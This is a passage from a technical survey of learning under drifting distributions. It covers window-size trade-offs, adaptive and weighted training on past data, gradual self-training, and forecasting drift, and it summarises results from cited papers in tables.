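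The second is staleness. An example that is k steps old has a label from a concept that may differ from the current one on a fraction kΔ of inputs. Averaged over the window, this comes to about mΔ/2. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total is

error ≈ d/m + mΔ

which is lowest at m = √(d/Δ), where it equals 2√(dΔ).

If the labels are noisy, even the best classifier makes mistakes, so one mistake no longer rules a classifier out. The learner has to compare error rates, and an error rate measured on m examples varies by chance by an amount of order 1/√m. The estimation error is therefore about √(d/m). Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, derive a bound of this form for a learner that trains on a window:

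excess error ≈ √(d/m) + mΔ

Excess error is the error beyond that of the best classifier in the set. Staleness counts twice toward it because old data can make the chosen classifier look better than it now is and the best one look worse. The sum is lowest at m = (d/4Δ²)^(1/3), where it is about 1.9 · (dΔ)^(1/3).

The table gives both sums for d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001.

| Examples in the window | Error, noise-free labels | Excess error, noisy labels |
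|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 300 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 2,900 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The best window has about 1,000 examples in the first case and about 2,900 in the second. When labels are noisy, the learner needs a longer window to average out the noise, even though the window then includes more outdated examples.

### Label noise sets the rate

The two formulas give different rates because of noise, not because the first setting holds P(X) fixed while the second lets the whole joint distribution move. In *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, Barve and Long also considered pure covariate shift, where the inputs drift but the labelling function is fixed and noise-free. They showed that any classifier consistent with the data reaches an error of ε if the input distribution changes by no more than about ε²/(d log(1/ε))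 per step. Apart from the logarithm, this is the same square-root rate as before.

Δ also has a different meaning in the two settings. In the first, it limits the share of inputs whose correct label changes. In the second, it limits how far the joint distribution moves, measured, for instance, by the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event.

In the two-feature example, the best classifier changes abruptly even though the joint distribution changes slowly. When p, the probability that S matches the label, falls from 0.9 to 0.1 by 0.0001 per example, the joint distribution moves by 0.0001 at every step. The best classifier stays the same for the first 1,500 steps, and then its prediction changes on 37.5% of inputs at once as p passes 0.75. A slow learner loses no accuracy at first, because the old and new rules are equally accurate at p = 0.75.

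### A floor that more old data cannot lower

With a fixed distribution, the error due to limited data shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. Under constant drift, the error levels off at a floor of order √(dΔ) without noise and (dΔ)^(1/3) with noise, because examples older than the best window add more error from drift than they remove by supplying more data. Halving the floor requires drift four times slower without noise and eight times slower with noise.

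A learner that trains on all data since the start can do much worse than the floor. In the two-feature example, it responds to the average of p so far, which is still 0.75 when p itself has fallen to 0.6. The learner therefore follows S until S is wrong 40% of the time, although V is wrong only 25% of the time. With a window of 1,000 examples, the average lags p by 0.05, and the learner switches to V at around p = 0.7. With a window of 100 examples, the lag is only 0.005, but the measured gap between the two error rates has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the learner would often pick the wrong rule by chance.

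Collecting labels more often lowers the error floor, because Δ is the change per example. Labelling eight times as many examples per day reduces Δ to an eighth and halves the error floor for noisy labels.

Helmbold and Long (1994) proved in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements* that, for linear classifiers and axis-aligned rectangles, no algorithm can achieve an error of ε in the worst case if the drift rate is above a constant times ε²/d, however much computing power it has.

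Their construction, as Hanneke and colleagues describe it, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal cells. In each cell, the inputs to the left of a movable boundary are positive and the rest are negative. A rough calculation shows why the boundaries are hard to track. In √(n/Δ) steps, every boundary can move by √(Δ/n) without exceeding the limit on the total drift. On average, only one example in that time falls in the stretch a given boundary has crossed, so the learner often has no evidence that it moved. The n stretches together make up √(nΔ) of the inputs. With n = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, each boundary can move by 0.001 in 1,000 steps, which leaves the labels of 1% of inputs in doubt.

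According to Hanneke and colleagues, an algorithm that Long published in 1999 matches this lower bound up to a constant. That constant is not small, so the theory shows how the minimum error grows with d and Δ but not its exact value. For n = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the lower bound on the error is only about 0.0014.

For noisy labels, Barve and Long proved that the tolerable drift is at most of order ε³/d, which matches the cube-root rate. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (2023) notes that earlier lower bounds covered only binary classification, and extends the analysis to estimating a distribution, where the same trade-off appears. Mazzetto (2024) explains in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* that the best possible error in estimating the probabilities of k categories under constant drift is of order (kΔ)^(1/3).

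Reaching the error floor can also take too much computation. Helmbold and Long's efficient method tolerates a drift rate of order ε²/(d² log(1/ε)), so its error is about √d times the floor, or roughly three times for d = 10. Hanneke and colleagues closed most of this gap for one case, linear classifiers through the origin with inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift rate

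The formulas for the best window require Δ, which a user rarely knows. Hanneke and colleagues avoid this, for noise-free labels, by counting mistakes:

1. Set an allowance for the mistakes a classifier may make on the last m examples: K · [d log(m/d) + log(1/δ)]. Here δ is the accepted probability of failure and K is a constant.
2. For each m, check whether some classifier stays within its allowance on the last m examples and on every shorter run of recent ones.
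3. Choose the largest m for which such a classifier exists.
4. Predict with the classifier whose mistakes are smallest relative to the allowance, judged by its worst run.

The current concept disagrees with a label that is k steps old with probability up to kΔ, so it disagrees with up to about m²Δ/2 of the last m labels. At the best window, m = √(d/Δ), this is d/2. In the worked example, this is about five disagreements in the last 1,000 examples, compared with 500 in the last 10,000. A learner that allows on the order of d disagreements therefore ends its window at about the right place without estimating Δ, even if the drift rate varies.

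The constant K in the proof is at least 145, which is too large for practical use. With d = 10, it allows more than 10,000 mistakes on a window of 10,000 examples. Every classifier would pass the check on any shorter window, including the best one, which has only 1,000 examples.

With noisy labels, this method fails for a more basic reason, because mistakes no longer indicate that the concept has changed. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, compare error rates instead:

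1. Start with a window of r = 1, the most recent example.
2. Find the classifier whose error rate differs most between the last r examples and the last 2r.
3. If the difference is no more than four times the estimation error expected with r examples, double r and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and train on the last r examples. If the data run out first, use the largest window reached.

Ordinary training can do step 2 without searching through every classifier. The learner flips the labels of the most recent r examples, leaves the labels of the r examples before them unchanged, and trains a classifier on all 2r. If nothing has drifted, a classifier that does well on one half does badly on the other, and its two error rates add up to about 1. The sum falls as the drift grows, and it can reach 0 if the labels of all inputs have reversed, because one classifier can then fit both halves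 perfectly.

Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee, apart from a very small logarithmic term. Without drift, the window grows to cover most of the data. The constant factor again matters in practice. For d = 10 and a steady drift of 0.00001, the difference in step 2 is rΔ/2. If the expected estimation error is √(d/r) and the measured difference equals the true one, the procedure stops at 32,768 examples. This window is 11 times as long as the best one, and its two error terms add up to 0.35 instead of 0.09. A smaller threshold would bring the window closer to the best one, but the proof would no longer apply.

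The adaptive method can also do better than one that knows Δ. In an example by Mazzetto and Upfal, the labels in two tiny intervals keep flipping. Consecutive distributions always differ by Δ, but none is further than Δ from the current one. A learner that relies on Δ alone has to assume that the drift may add up. For Δ = 0.00001, it would use about 2,000 examples and could guarantee only that its error is at most about 0.02. The adaptive method can use all the data, and its error approaches Δ. Old data is useful when the distribution it came from is close to the current one, and this can be true even if the distribution has changed at every step.

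The procedure requires a class of classifiers for which the learner can find the one with the lowest training error, or come provably close, which is computationally hard for many classes. It also relies on a worst-case formula, set in advance, for how fast the estimation error falls as r grows. Mazzetto removed the need for this formula when estimating the probabilities of categories, by measuring from the data how hard the distribution is to estimate. This helps when the number of categories is unknown and changes over time, as with an online retailer's product range.

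### Weighting the past instead of cutting it off

A window gives full weight to an example of age m and none to the one before it. Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Theory and Algorithm for Batch Distribution Drift Problems*, analyse arbitrary weights. Let q_i be the weight of example i, with all the weights adding up to 1. With high probability, the current expected loss of any predictor is at most

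Σ q_i · loss_i + Σ_s q_s · disc(s) + a complexity term + a constant · √(Σ q_i²)

In the second sum, q_s is the total weight on time segment s, and disc(s) is the segment's discrepancy, the largest amount by which any available predictor's expected loss is higher now than it was in segment s. The last term falls as the effective sample size, 1/Σ q_i², rises. Importance weighting for covariate shift uses the same effective sample size.

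Under steady drift, giving recent examples more weight improves little on a window that weights its examples equally. A window of m examples has an effective sample size of m and an average age of m/2. Exponential weights, which shrink by a fixed factor with each step into the past, have the same ratio of average age to effective sample size. The best weights decrease linearly to zero with age, and they lower the cube-root bound by only about 4%.

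Weighting is more useful when an older segment resembles the present more than a recent one does, because a window can't include the older segment without the recent one. Awasthi and colleagues tested this with three segments of artificial data. The first and third had the same distribution, and the second had some of its labels reversed in sign. Their algorithm, SDRIFT, gave the second segment less weight as more of its labels were reversed. Even with all of them reversed, SDRIFT did better than training on the third segment alone, because it could still use the first.

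SDRIFT estimates each segment's discrepancy from labelled examples, then alternates between adjusting the weights and refitting the predictor. It can also use the segments' order to refine these estimates, since the discrepancies of two neighbouring segments cannot differ by more than the distance between those segments. Estimating a discrepancy takes many examples per segment, so the learner again has to cut a continuous stream into windows.

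On five regression datasets, Awasthi and colleagues compared SDRIFT with exponential weights and with kernel mean matching, which weights old examples to make their inputs resemble the current ones. The figures are squared errors relative to a model trained only on the current segment.

| Dataset | Matching the inputs | Exponential weights | SDRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 1.19 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
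| Airline | 2.45 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gas | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| News | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Traffic | 2.30 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

SDRIFT had the lowest error on all five datasets, but its lead over exponential weights is clear only on the gas and traffic data. On the others, the lead is about as large as the variation between runs. Matching the inputs more than doubled the error on two datasets. Awasthi and colleagues attribute such failures to the method ignoring labels and giving every old segment the same total weight, however different it is. In all the datasets except gas, the time component is a month, a weekday or an hour. Such segments may recur like categories, so the results are weaker evidence about slow drift in one direction.

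### A model in which exponential weights are optimal

Exponential weights are common in practice, especially in finance, but the worst-case bounds give no particular reason to prefer them. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, derive them from a model of random drift. They assume that many small, unpredictable changes affect both inputs and labels. The model divides the possible examples into many bins. In each period t, it multiplies the probability of every bin by a random factor W_t with mean 1. The factors are independent between bins but correlated over time.

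If the learner gives weight β_k to the data from k periods ago, its expected excess error in the next period, T + 1, is proportional to

E[(W_{T+1} − Σ β_k · W_{T+1−k})²] + r · Σ β_k²

The first term measures how well the weighted past predicts the next period's distribution. The second is sampling noise, and r is large when there are few examples per period. Familiar methods appear as special cases:

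- If sampling noise dominates, the best choice is to pool all the data equally.
- If there is plenty of data and each period's factor is a fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh noise, the latest period gets weight φ. The remaining 1 − φ is spread evenly over the whole past.
- If each period also has a temporary disturbance that does not carry over to the next, the latest period alone is misleading, and the best weights decline exponentially, again with an even part added.

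For example, the weights in the last case could be 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on, adding up to 0.8, with the other 0.2 spread evenly. Spreading some of the weight evenly makes sense because the model assumes the distribution wanders around a fixed centre. A steady trend, such as the fall of p from 0.9 to 0.1, violates this assumption. Jeong and colleagues intend the method for the random changes that remain after a user has dealt with predictable trends.

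They first tested it on the yearbook portraits from *Wild-Time*, by refitting the last layer of existing models with weights of this form. Accuracy improved for 10 of the 11 training methods. It rose from 80.9% to 84.0% for ordinary training and from 78.0% to 80.2% for IRM, but fell from 76.4% to 76.2% for GroupDRO. The comparison is with the original models, not with models refitted on equally weighted data, so part of the gain may come from the refitting itself.

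In a second test, the task was to predict the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices between 2006 and 2012, with weekly updates. The method had clearly lower errors than equal weighting, whether that used all the data in the method's window or only the last ten weeks. Its errors did not differ significantly from those of exponential weighting (p = 0.57), and the weights it learned looked roughly exponential. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the model could explain why exponential weighting works so well. The resemblance is weak evidence for this, because they required the weights to decrease with age and used exponential weights to set the upper limit on the learned weights.

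### When covariate drift is charged as well

Most of these bounds measure change in the joint distribution, so covariate drift counts as a reason to discard old data. In Mohri and Muñoz Medina's analysis, the discrepancy between two periods is the largest difference in any available classifier's error, which can be large even when only the mix of inputs has changed.

In the earlier example, type A and type B inputs each have their own threshold, and half of each type's inputs lie above it. Suppose the share of type A falls steadily from 90% to 10% over 8,000 examples, and the learner can set a separate threshold for each type. A classifier that labels type B correctly but labels every type A input positive has an error of 45% at the start and 5% at the end. The discrepancy between start and end is therefore 0.4, or 0.00005 per step. With d = 2, the noise-free formula gives a window of 200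 examples and an error of 0.02.

Yet every old label is still correct. Suppose no input is more than c times as common now as in the N old examples on average. A classifier's current error is then at most c times its average error over the old distributions. If the set of classifiers contains the correct rule, training on all the old data brings that average error down to about d/N, so the current error is at most about

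c · d/N

Here c is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and with all 8,000 examples the result is about 0.0005, a fortieth of what the window formula gives. If c stays bounded, the error also keeps falling as N grows, with no floor. A similar argument works for noisy labels if the set contains the Bayes classifier.

Both conditions are necessary. A learner with a single threshold for both types needs to forget old data, because its best threshold depends on the mix of types. If the inputs keep moving into regions where the old data are sparse, c grows without limit.

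The choice of distance between distributions can remove some of the unnecessary penalty for drift from the bound. In an example from Mohri and Muñoz Medina, the inputs move up or down in a plane while the classifiers use only the horizontal coordinate. The two input distributions can have almost no overlap, yet their discrepancy is zero, so the bound is the same as without drift. Another option is to set separate limits on drift in the input distribution and drift in the concept, as *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) does.

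The adaptive window of Mazzetto and Upfal does not make this distinction. In the example with two thresholds, its test compares overall error rates, so with enough data it reacts to the changing mix and stops extending the window. The last 1,000 examples contain only about 150 of type A, compared with 4,000 in the full data. To keep the older type A examples, the learner would have to check that their labels are still correct, which the test does not do.

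## Is gradual change easier to handle than a sudden one?

A learner that receives new labels can track a changing concept by retraining on recent examples. If the labels stop, a sudden change may leave it with inputs that look nothing like its labeled examples. A gradual change passes through intermediate stages, so the learner can extend its old labels to new inputs one stage at a time, or measure the direction of the drift and forecast where it will go.

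### Carrying labels forward

Suppose each input is a single number. At first, the negative examples lie between −2 and −1 and the positive ones between 1 and 2, in equal numbers, so a threshold at 0 makes no errors. Both groups then shift right by 0.5 a month. After six months, the negatives lie between 1 and 2, where the positives used to be, and the positives lie between 4 and 5. The original model now classifies every example as positive and is wrong half the time. Unlabelled data from the sixth month alone cannot correct it, because the model would label all of those examples positive.

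Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analyse a method that uses the months in between. Gradual self-training works as follows:

1. Train a model on the labelled data.
2. Use the model to label the next batch of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model on these pseudo-labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later batch.

After the first month, the negatives lie between −1.5 and −0.5 and the positives between 1.5 and 2.5. The old threshold still labels all of them correctly. A new model then puts its threshold in the middle of the gap, at 0.5. After six rounds the threshold is at 3, and the model still makes no errors. An input of 1.5 was positive at the start and is negative at the end, so the method has followed a concept shift without any new labels.

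The theory behind the method requires a gap, or margin, between the classes at every step, and from one step to the next each example must move by less than this margin. The best classifier may change over time, but the share of each label must stay the same.

Something in the training must also make the new model differ from the old one. In the example, a threshold at 0 fits the first batch of pseudo-labels perfectly, so a learner with no preference for the middle of the gap could leave it there. By the third month, that threshold would mislabel half the negatives. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, this preference comes from regularisation, which penalises complex or extreme models. The pseudo-labels must also be definite classes rather than probabilities. The old model already reproduces its own probabilities exactly, so training on them need not change the model.

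Kumar and colleagues compared gradual self-training with three alternatives in three tests. The first used artificial data with two drifting classes. The second used handwritten digits that rotate from upright to an angle of 55 to 60 degrees. In the third, the model was trained on labelled yearbook portraits from 1905 to 1935 and had to predict students' recorded gender in portraits from 1969 to 1973.

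| Method | Artificial data | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the end point only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The comparison with pooled data is the most informative because both methods use the same unlabelled inputs, but only one uses their order. Using the order raises accuracy by 50 percentage points on the digits and by 5 on the portraits, where accuracy remains far below the 98% that the model reached on held-out portraits from the labelled years.

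The ingredients from the theory also matter in neural networks. In a separate run, removing regularisation lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 45.8% on the digits and from 82.6% to 76.5% on the portraits. The gap on the digits remained above 30 points when Kumar and colleagues increased the number of digits from 2,000 to 20,000, whereas in ordinary training regularisation matters less as the data grow.

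### How errors build up

The example on the number line has no errors to begin with. If the first model makes some mistakes, the second one trains on them. Kumar and colleagues prove that in one step

new loss ≤ [2 / (1 − ρR)] · old loss + α* + a sampling error of order 1/√n

Here ρ is the furthest any example has to move, 1/R is the margin, α* is the lowest loss any available classifier could reach on the new data, and n is the number of unlabelled examples per step. If each step is half the margin, the first factor is 4. Under the bound for the whole sequence, a loss of 1% could then grow to as much as 64% after two steps. After three steps, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Taking many tiny steps does not help, because the factor never falls below 2.

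Kumar and colleagues show that this exponential growth can occur by constructing a case in which a loss of 1% reaches 50% within 14 steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. They also show that self-training can double a model's loss even without drift. Avoiding this growth in error requires stronger assumptions. If each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud and the first model is close to the best one, the ideal version of the method, given unlimited data, finds the best classifier at every step, so errors do not accumulate.

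Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one that grows linearly in the number of steps, T:

final error ≤ initial error + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Here Δ is the average distance between neighbouring distributions, measured by how far examples and their labels have to move, so TΔ is the length of the whole path. The result covers more loss functions than the earlier one and doesn't require a gap between the classes.

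It does not, however, show that self-training works better than leaving the model unchanged. Wang and colleagues' first lemma says that the error of any fixed classifier changes by at most a constant times the distance between two distributions, so the original model's final error is at most its initial error plus O(TΔ), without the sampling terms. The older bound does show a benefit in its narrower setting: with a clean gap, no initial error and unlimited data, self-training is guaranteed to end with no error, whereas the original model may be wrong on every example.

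Wang and colleagues also conclude that there is a best number of steps. In their experiments on four datasets, the final error fell and then rose as they added intermediate domains. The rise fits the T/√n term, which represents accumulated pseudo-labelling errors. The fall is harder to derive from the bound, which favours as few steps as possible for a path of fixed length. With n = 1,000, the two sampling terms add up to about 0.06 for one step and 0.33 for ten, leaving out constants and logarithms. Kumar and colleagues' condition probably explains the fall better, since with too few steps each one is larger than the margin.

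### Constructing the missing steps

Sometimes a learner has data from the start and end of a shift but little from in between. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) proposes a method, GOAT, that constructs the missing stages. GOAT converts the inputs to neural network features and matches each old example to new ones by optimal transport, which minimises the total movement. It then places artificial examples along the straight line between each matched pair and runs gradual self-training through them. These lines give the shortest path between the two distributions, which minimises the TΔ term.

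The table compares self-training on the real domains alone with GOAT, which adds constructed domains between them. The GOAT figures are the best of four settings for the number of constructed domains, so they slightly overstate GOAT's performance.

| Dataset | Real intermediate domains | Real domains only | With constructed domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 50.3% | 48.5% |
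| Digits rotated by 45 degrees | 4 | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Digits with brighter pixels | 0 | 40.5% | 79.1% |
| Digits with brighter pixels | 4 | 77.4% | 91.8% |
| Portraits | 0 | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Portraits | 4 | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| Forest type, by distance from water | 0 | 63.0% | 66.5% |
| Forest type, by distance from water | 4 | 67.7% | 69.7% |

The method works best when the real change follows a straight line. Brightening an image adds the same amount to every pixel, so the midpoint between the dark and bright versions is a half-brightened image. The midpoint between an upright digit and a rotated one is generally not a digit at half the angle, and the constructed domains did not help with rotation until real ones had divided it into short arcs. On the portraits, four real domains added about 9 points, and the constructed ones added between 1 and 2.

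GOAT also assumes that the relation between features and labels is the same in every domain, so it can measure distances without labels. It is therefore a method for covariate shift in the feature space, whereas Kumar and colleagues' theory allows that relation to change.

Wang and Huang (2025), in *GDO*, smooth the transition by changing the training loss instead of the data. Their method, gradual domain osmosis, trains on two neighbouring domains at once:

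(1 − λ) · loss on domain i + λ · loss on domain i + 1

Both losses use the model's own pseudo-labels, and λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Wang and Huang report 97.6% on rotated digits, compared with 83.8% for gradual self-training. The comparison does not appear to be like for like, because Kumar and colleagues obtained the 83.8% on digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, while Wang and Huang describe a rotation of 45 degrees. On the portraits they report 86.1%, about the same as the best earlier method in their table, and on forest type 74.2%, compared with 73.5% for self-training. Their error bound cannot hold in general, because with no drift and unlimited data it would make the error shrink to zero as domains are added, even when noisy labels make zero error impossible.

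### When only the inputs drift

Under pure covariate shift, the old labels remain correct, so the learner does not need pseudo-labels. It can use importance weights to make the old examples match the current mix of inputs. Estimating these weights normally requires a large batch of current inputs, but under continuous drift there may be only one input from each distribution.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*, update the weights as each input arrives. They estimate each weight, the density ratio P_new(x)/P_old(x), by logistic regression, as with a single shift. They run several copies of this regression over stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds. A second algorithm combines the copies, giving more influence to those that have recently done well, so the learner does not need to know the drift rate or choose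 a window in advance. The learner then retrains its predictor on the old labelled data with the combined weights.

The guarantee depends on V, the sum of all the changes in the input distribution over T rounds. With N₀ labelled examples, the average excess error is at most of order

1/√N₀ + max{(V/T)^(1/3), 1/√T}

leaving out logarithms. V/T is the average drift per round, so the error grows with the cube root of the drift rate, as it does for a learner that tracks a concept from noisy labels.

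This bound is no better for gradual change than for sudden change. If the share of one type of input goes from 90% to 10%, V is the same whether the change takes one round or 10,000. The method does require the density ratio to stay below a fixed limit, so every kind of current input must have been reasonably common in the labelled data. Gradual self-training can move into regions where the learner never had a label, as in the number line example, but importance weighting cannot.

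Zhang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of two distributions, with five unlabelled inputs per round. In one test the mixture changed slowly from one distribution to the other, and in another it switched abruptly back and forth. The figures are average error rates. The third column gives the best result among five methods that used only the current round's inputs.

| Dataset and pattern | No adaptation | Current inputs only | All past inputs | Zhang and colleagues |
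|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, slow | 39.6% | 37.9% | 37.4% | 35.9% |
| Diabetes, switching | 37.9% | 37.0% | 39.2% | 36.5% |
| Breast cancer, slow | 10.3% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Breast cancer, switching | 9.9% | 6.5% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Digits, slow | 8.2% | 6.2% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| Digits, switching | 11.3% | 10.2% | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| Objects, slow | 29.2% | 29.2% | 28.2% | 27.8% |
| Objects, switching | 34.8% | 33.6% | 32.6% | 31.1% |

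The method reduced the error more under slow change on two datasets and more under switching on the other two. Slow change was easier to handle when the weights were estimated from all past inputs. This approach beat no adaptation on all four datasets when the change was slow, but increased the error on two of them when the mixture switched. The diabetes results are uncertain because they varied by about 6 points between runs.

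### Small steps that leave no trace in the inputs

All of these methods learn about the drift from the inputs, so they fail if the concept changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a disc, and a straight line through the centre separates positives from negatives. The line slowly rotates. Few labels change from one day to the next, and no example has to move far, but the inputs look the same every day. A model that labels the new inputs and retrains on those labels gets its own line back, so after half a turn it is wrong everywhere. The density ratio is always 1 at every point, and GOAT would have no two differing input distributions to interpolate between.

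The number-line example avoids this because a gap separates the classes. The gap has to move when the concept moves, and it is visible without labels.

The two-feature example shows that the earlier impossibility result still holds when the change is gradual. At the start, V matches the label with probability 0.75 and S with probability 0.9. In one possible future, S's accuracy falls steadily to 0.1 while V's stays the same. In another, V's accuracy falls steadily to 0.25 while S's stays the same. These futures end at the two distributions from the earlier result, which have the same inputs but opposite best predictions. At every step, each feature still equals 1 half the time and the two features agree equally often in both futures, so the unlabelled data have the same distribution in both. No method can follow both futures without labels or outside knowledge of which feature is stable.

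The drift rate in this example can be arbitrarily low, but it measures changes in probability, while Kumar and colleagues' condition concerns distance. When S becomes less accurate, a few positive examples jump from S = 1 to S = 0 and a few negative ones from S = 0 to S = 1, while the rest stay where they are. Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of change on the rotating digits by mixing in a growing share of fully rotated digits instead of turning them gradually. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, about the same as the 33.0% from adapting directly to the end point.

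Two classes can meet even when examples move only short distances. If two clouds of points drift toward each other, overlap, and then separate, the classes may have passed through each other or turned back. Kumar and colleagues rule this out in their analysis of bell-shaped classes by assuming that the classes never come too close.

### Forecasting the drift

Temporal domain generalisation uses labelled data from past periods to forecast how inputs will relate to labels in a future period. It can handle changes in P(Y | X) that leave P(X) unchanged, because the past labels show how the relation has been changing.

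Suppose that p, the probability that S matches the label, falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.7 over 8,000 labelled examples. If the trend continues, p will be 0.65 after another 2,000. The latest 1,000 examples give an estimate of about 0.71, which is already out of date. A straight line fitted to all 8,000 predicts 0.65 with a standard error of about 0.01. The line's level and slope are fixed, so old examples remain useful for estimating it, and the error keeps falling as examples accumulate instead of levelling off as it does for a learner that uses a window.

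A forecast of this kind doesn't help if p changes at random. Suppose the monthly changes are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The best forecast for any later month is then the current value, which has a typical error of 2s after four months. A learner that assumes the last month's change will continue has a typical error of about 4.5s over the same period.

Random steps also move p less far than steady ones. Over 8,000 examples, steps of 0.000025 in the same direction move p by 0.2, while steps of the same size in random directions typically move it by about 0.002. A bound on the drift rate is the same in both cases, although a learner facing random steps could use almost all of its old data. The two cases can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a short stretch of a random walk often looks like a trend. A real trend also has to stop at some point, because p cannot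 fall below 0, which the line above would reach after another 28,000 examples.

Several methods use neural networks to learn the trend. Gradient interpolation, as described in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024), gives the network the time as an input and uses a special loss function to make it extrapolate. DRAIN uses a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, to predict how a model's parameters will change from one period to the next. SYNC, the causal method tested on the yearbook portraits, models drift in the features instead. Helli and colleagues left gradient interpolation and DRAIN out of their main comparison because they consider both unable to extrapolate beyond the near future.

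### Learning to forecast from artificial drift

Drift-Resilient TabPFN learns from millions of artificial datasets how drift tends to continue. It builds on TabPFN, a neural network that takes a whole table of labelled examples as its input and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Helli and colleagues trained the new version as follows:

1. Generate a random causal model, in which each variable depends on some of the others plus noise. Choose some variables as features and one as the label.
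2. Select a few of the causal links to change over time. A second random causal model takes the date as its input and outputs the strength of these links.
3. Generate examples for a series of dates, and divide them into an earlier part with labels and a later part without.
4. Train the network to predict the later labels from the earlier examples.
5. Repeat this for about 31 million artificial datasets.

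A user then gives the trained network a real dated table and new rows from a later date, and the network predicts the labels of the new rows in a single pass. Because the features, the label and the changing links are placed at random, the training data include covariate shift, label shift, concept shift and mixtures of them. The network approximates Bayesian inference, in effect averaging over the histories of drift that could have produced the data. In a test with moving clusters of points, it was given four periods and had to predict the next three. It moved the boundaries between the clusters onwards and its predictions became less confident with each period, while ordinary TabPFN mostly kept the old boundaries.

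Helli and colleagues compared it with other methods on 8 synthetic and 10 real datasets. The table gives F1 scores on later periods. F1 is a measure of accuracy that takes account of rare classes and has a maximum of 1. CatBoost is a widely used method based on decision trees, and ERM here is a neural network trained in the ordinary way.

| Method | Training data | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
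| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | All periods, with dates | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Ordinary TabPFN | All periods, with dates | 0.567 | 0.661 |
| Ordinary TabPFN | All periods, without dates | 0.467 | 0.668 |
| Ordinary TabPFN | Latest period only | 0.574 | 0.637 |
| CatBoost | All periods, with dates | 0.588 | 0.646 |
| CatBoost | All periods, without dates | 0.476 | 0.642 |
| CatBoost | Latest period only | 0.564 | 0.627 |
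| ERM | All periods, with dates | 0.489 | 0.553 |
| ERM | All periods, without dates | 0.487 | 0.545 |
| ERM | Latest period only | 0.566 | 0.498 |

On the synthetic data, the new method is 0.11 ahead of the best alternative. On the real data, its lead over ordinary TabPFN without dates is only 0.014, about the size of the uncertainty in each figure, and its AUROC is 0.822 against 0.820. But it gives more realistic probabilities on the real data, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.062, compared with 0.083 for the best alternative.

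Using only the latest period's data, rather than pooling all periods without dates, helped all three of the other methods on the synthetic data and hurt all three on the real data. The real datasets evidently changed slowly enough that losing examples did more harm than including old ones.

SYNC also made large gains on artificial drift and small ones on real data. Helli and colleagues suggest that their synthetic datasets shift more strongly and that real shifts are more complex and harder to extrapolate. Real drift may also contain more random wandering, which no forecasting method could predict. Helli and colleagues had to shrink some of the real datasets because the computation their method needs grows with the square of the number of examples.

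### When a sudden change is easier

When labels arrive promptly, a single jump can cause fewer mistakes than continual drift. Suppose the labels have no noise, the set of classifiers has VC dimension 10, and the learner knows when the jump happened. It can then discard its old data and start again. Its error after m new examples is about 10/m, so it makes roughly 80 mistakes over the next 10,000 examples, however large the jump was. Under steady drift at a rate of 0.00001 per example, a learner that trains on the best window of recent examples has an error of about 2%, or 200 mistakes over the same period, even though the labels of at most 10% of inputs change in that time. Both figures leave out constant factors.

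A learner usually has to detect a change before it can respond, and a gradual change takes longer to detect. Suppose the error from following S jumps from 10% to 30%. Comparing 100 labelled examples from before the jump with 100 from after it gives a difference of more than three and a half standard errors. If the error instead rises by the same amount over 8,000 examples, two neighbouring windows of 100 differ by only a quarter of a percentage point. Each window needs about 1,700 examples to give an equally clear signal. By the end of the second window, the error from following S has reached about 19%, which is still below the 25% from following V, so the delay does little harm in this case.

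A model that trains on its own pseudo-labels may show no sign that it is failing. In the example of the rotating line, its predictions would match its pseudo-labels perfectly throughout, even after every prediction had become wrong.

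## How can one tell which kind of shift a dataset contains?

Correct labels from a new period show how much a model's accuracy has fallen, but not whether it fell because the inputs became harder or because the relation between inputs and labels changed. Reweighting the old data can help with harder inputs, while a changed relation usually calls for new labels or for input variables that the old data lacked.

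### Dividing a loss of accuracy by cause

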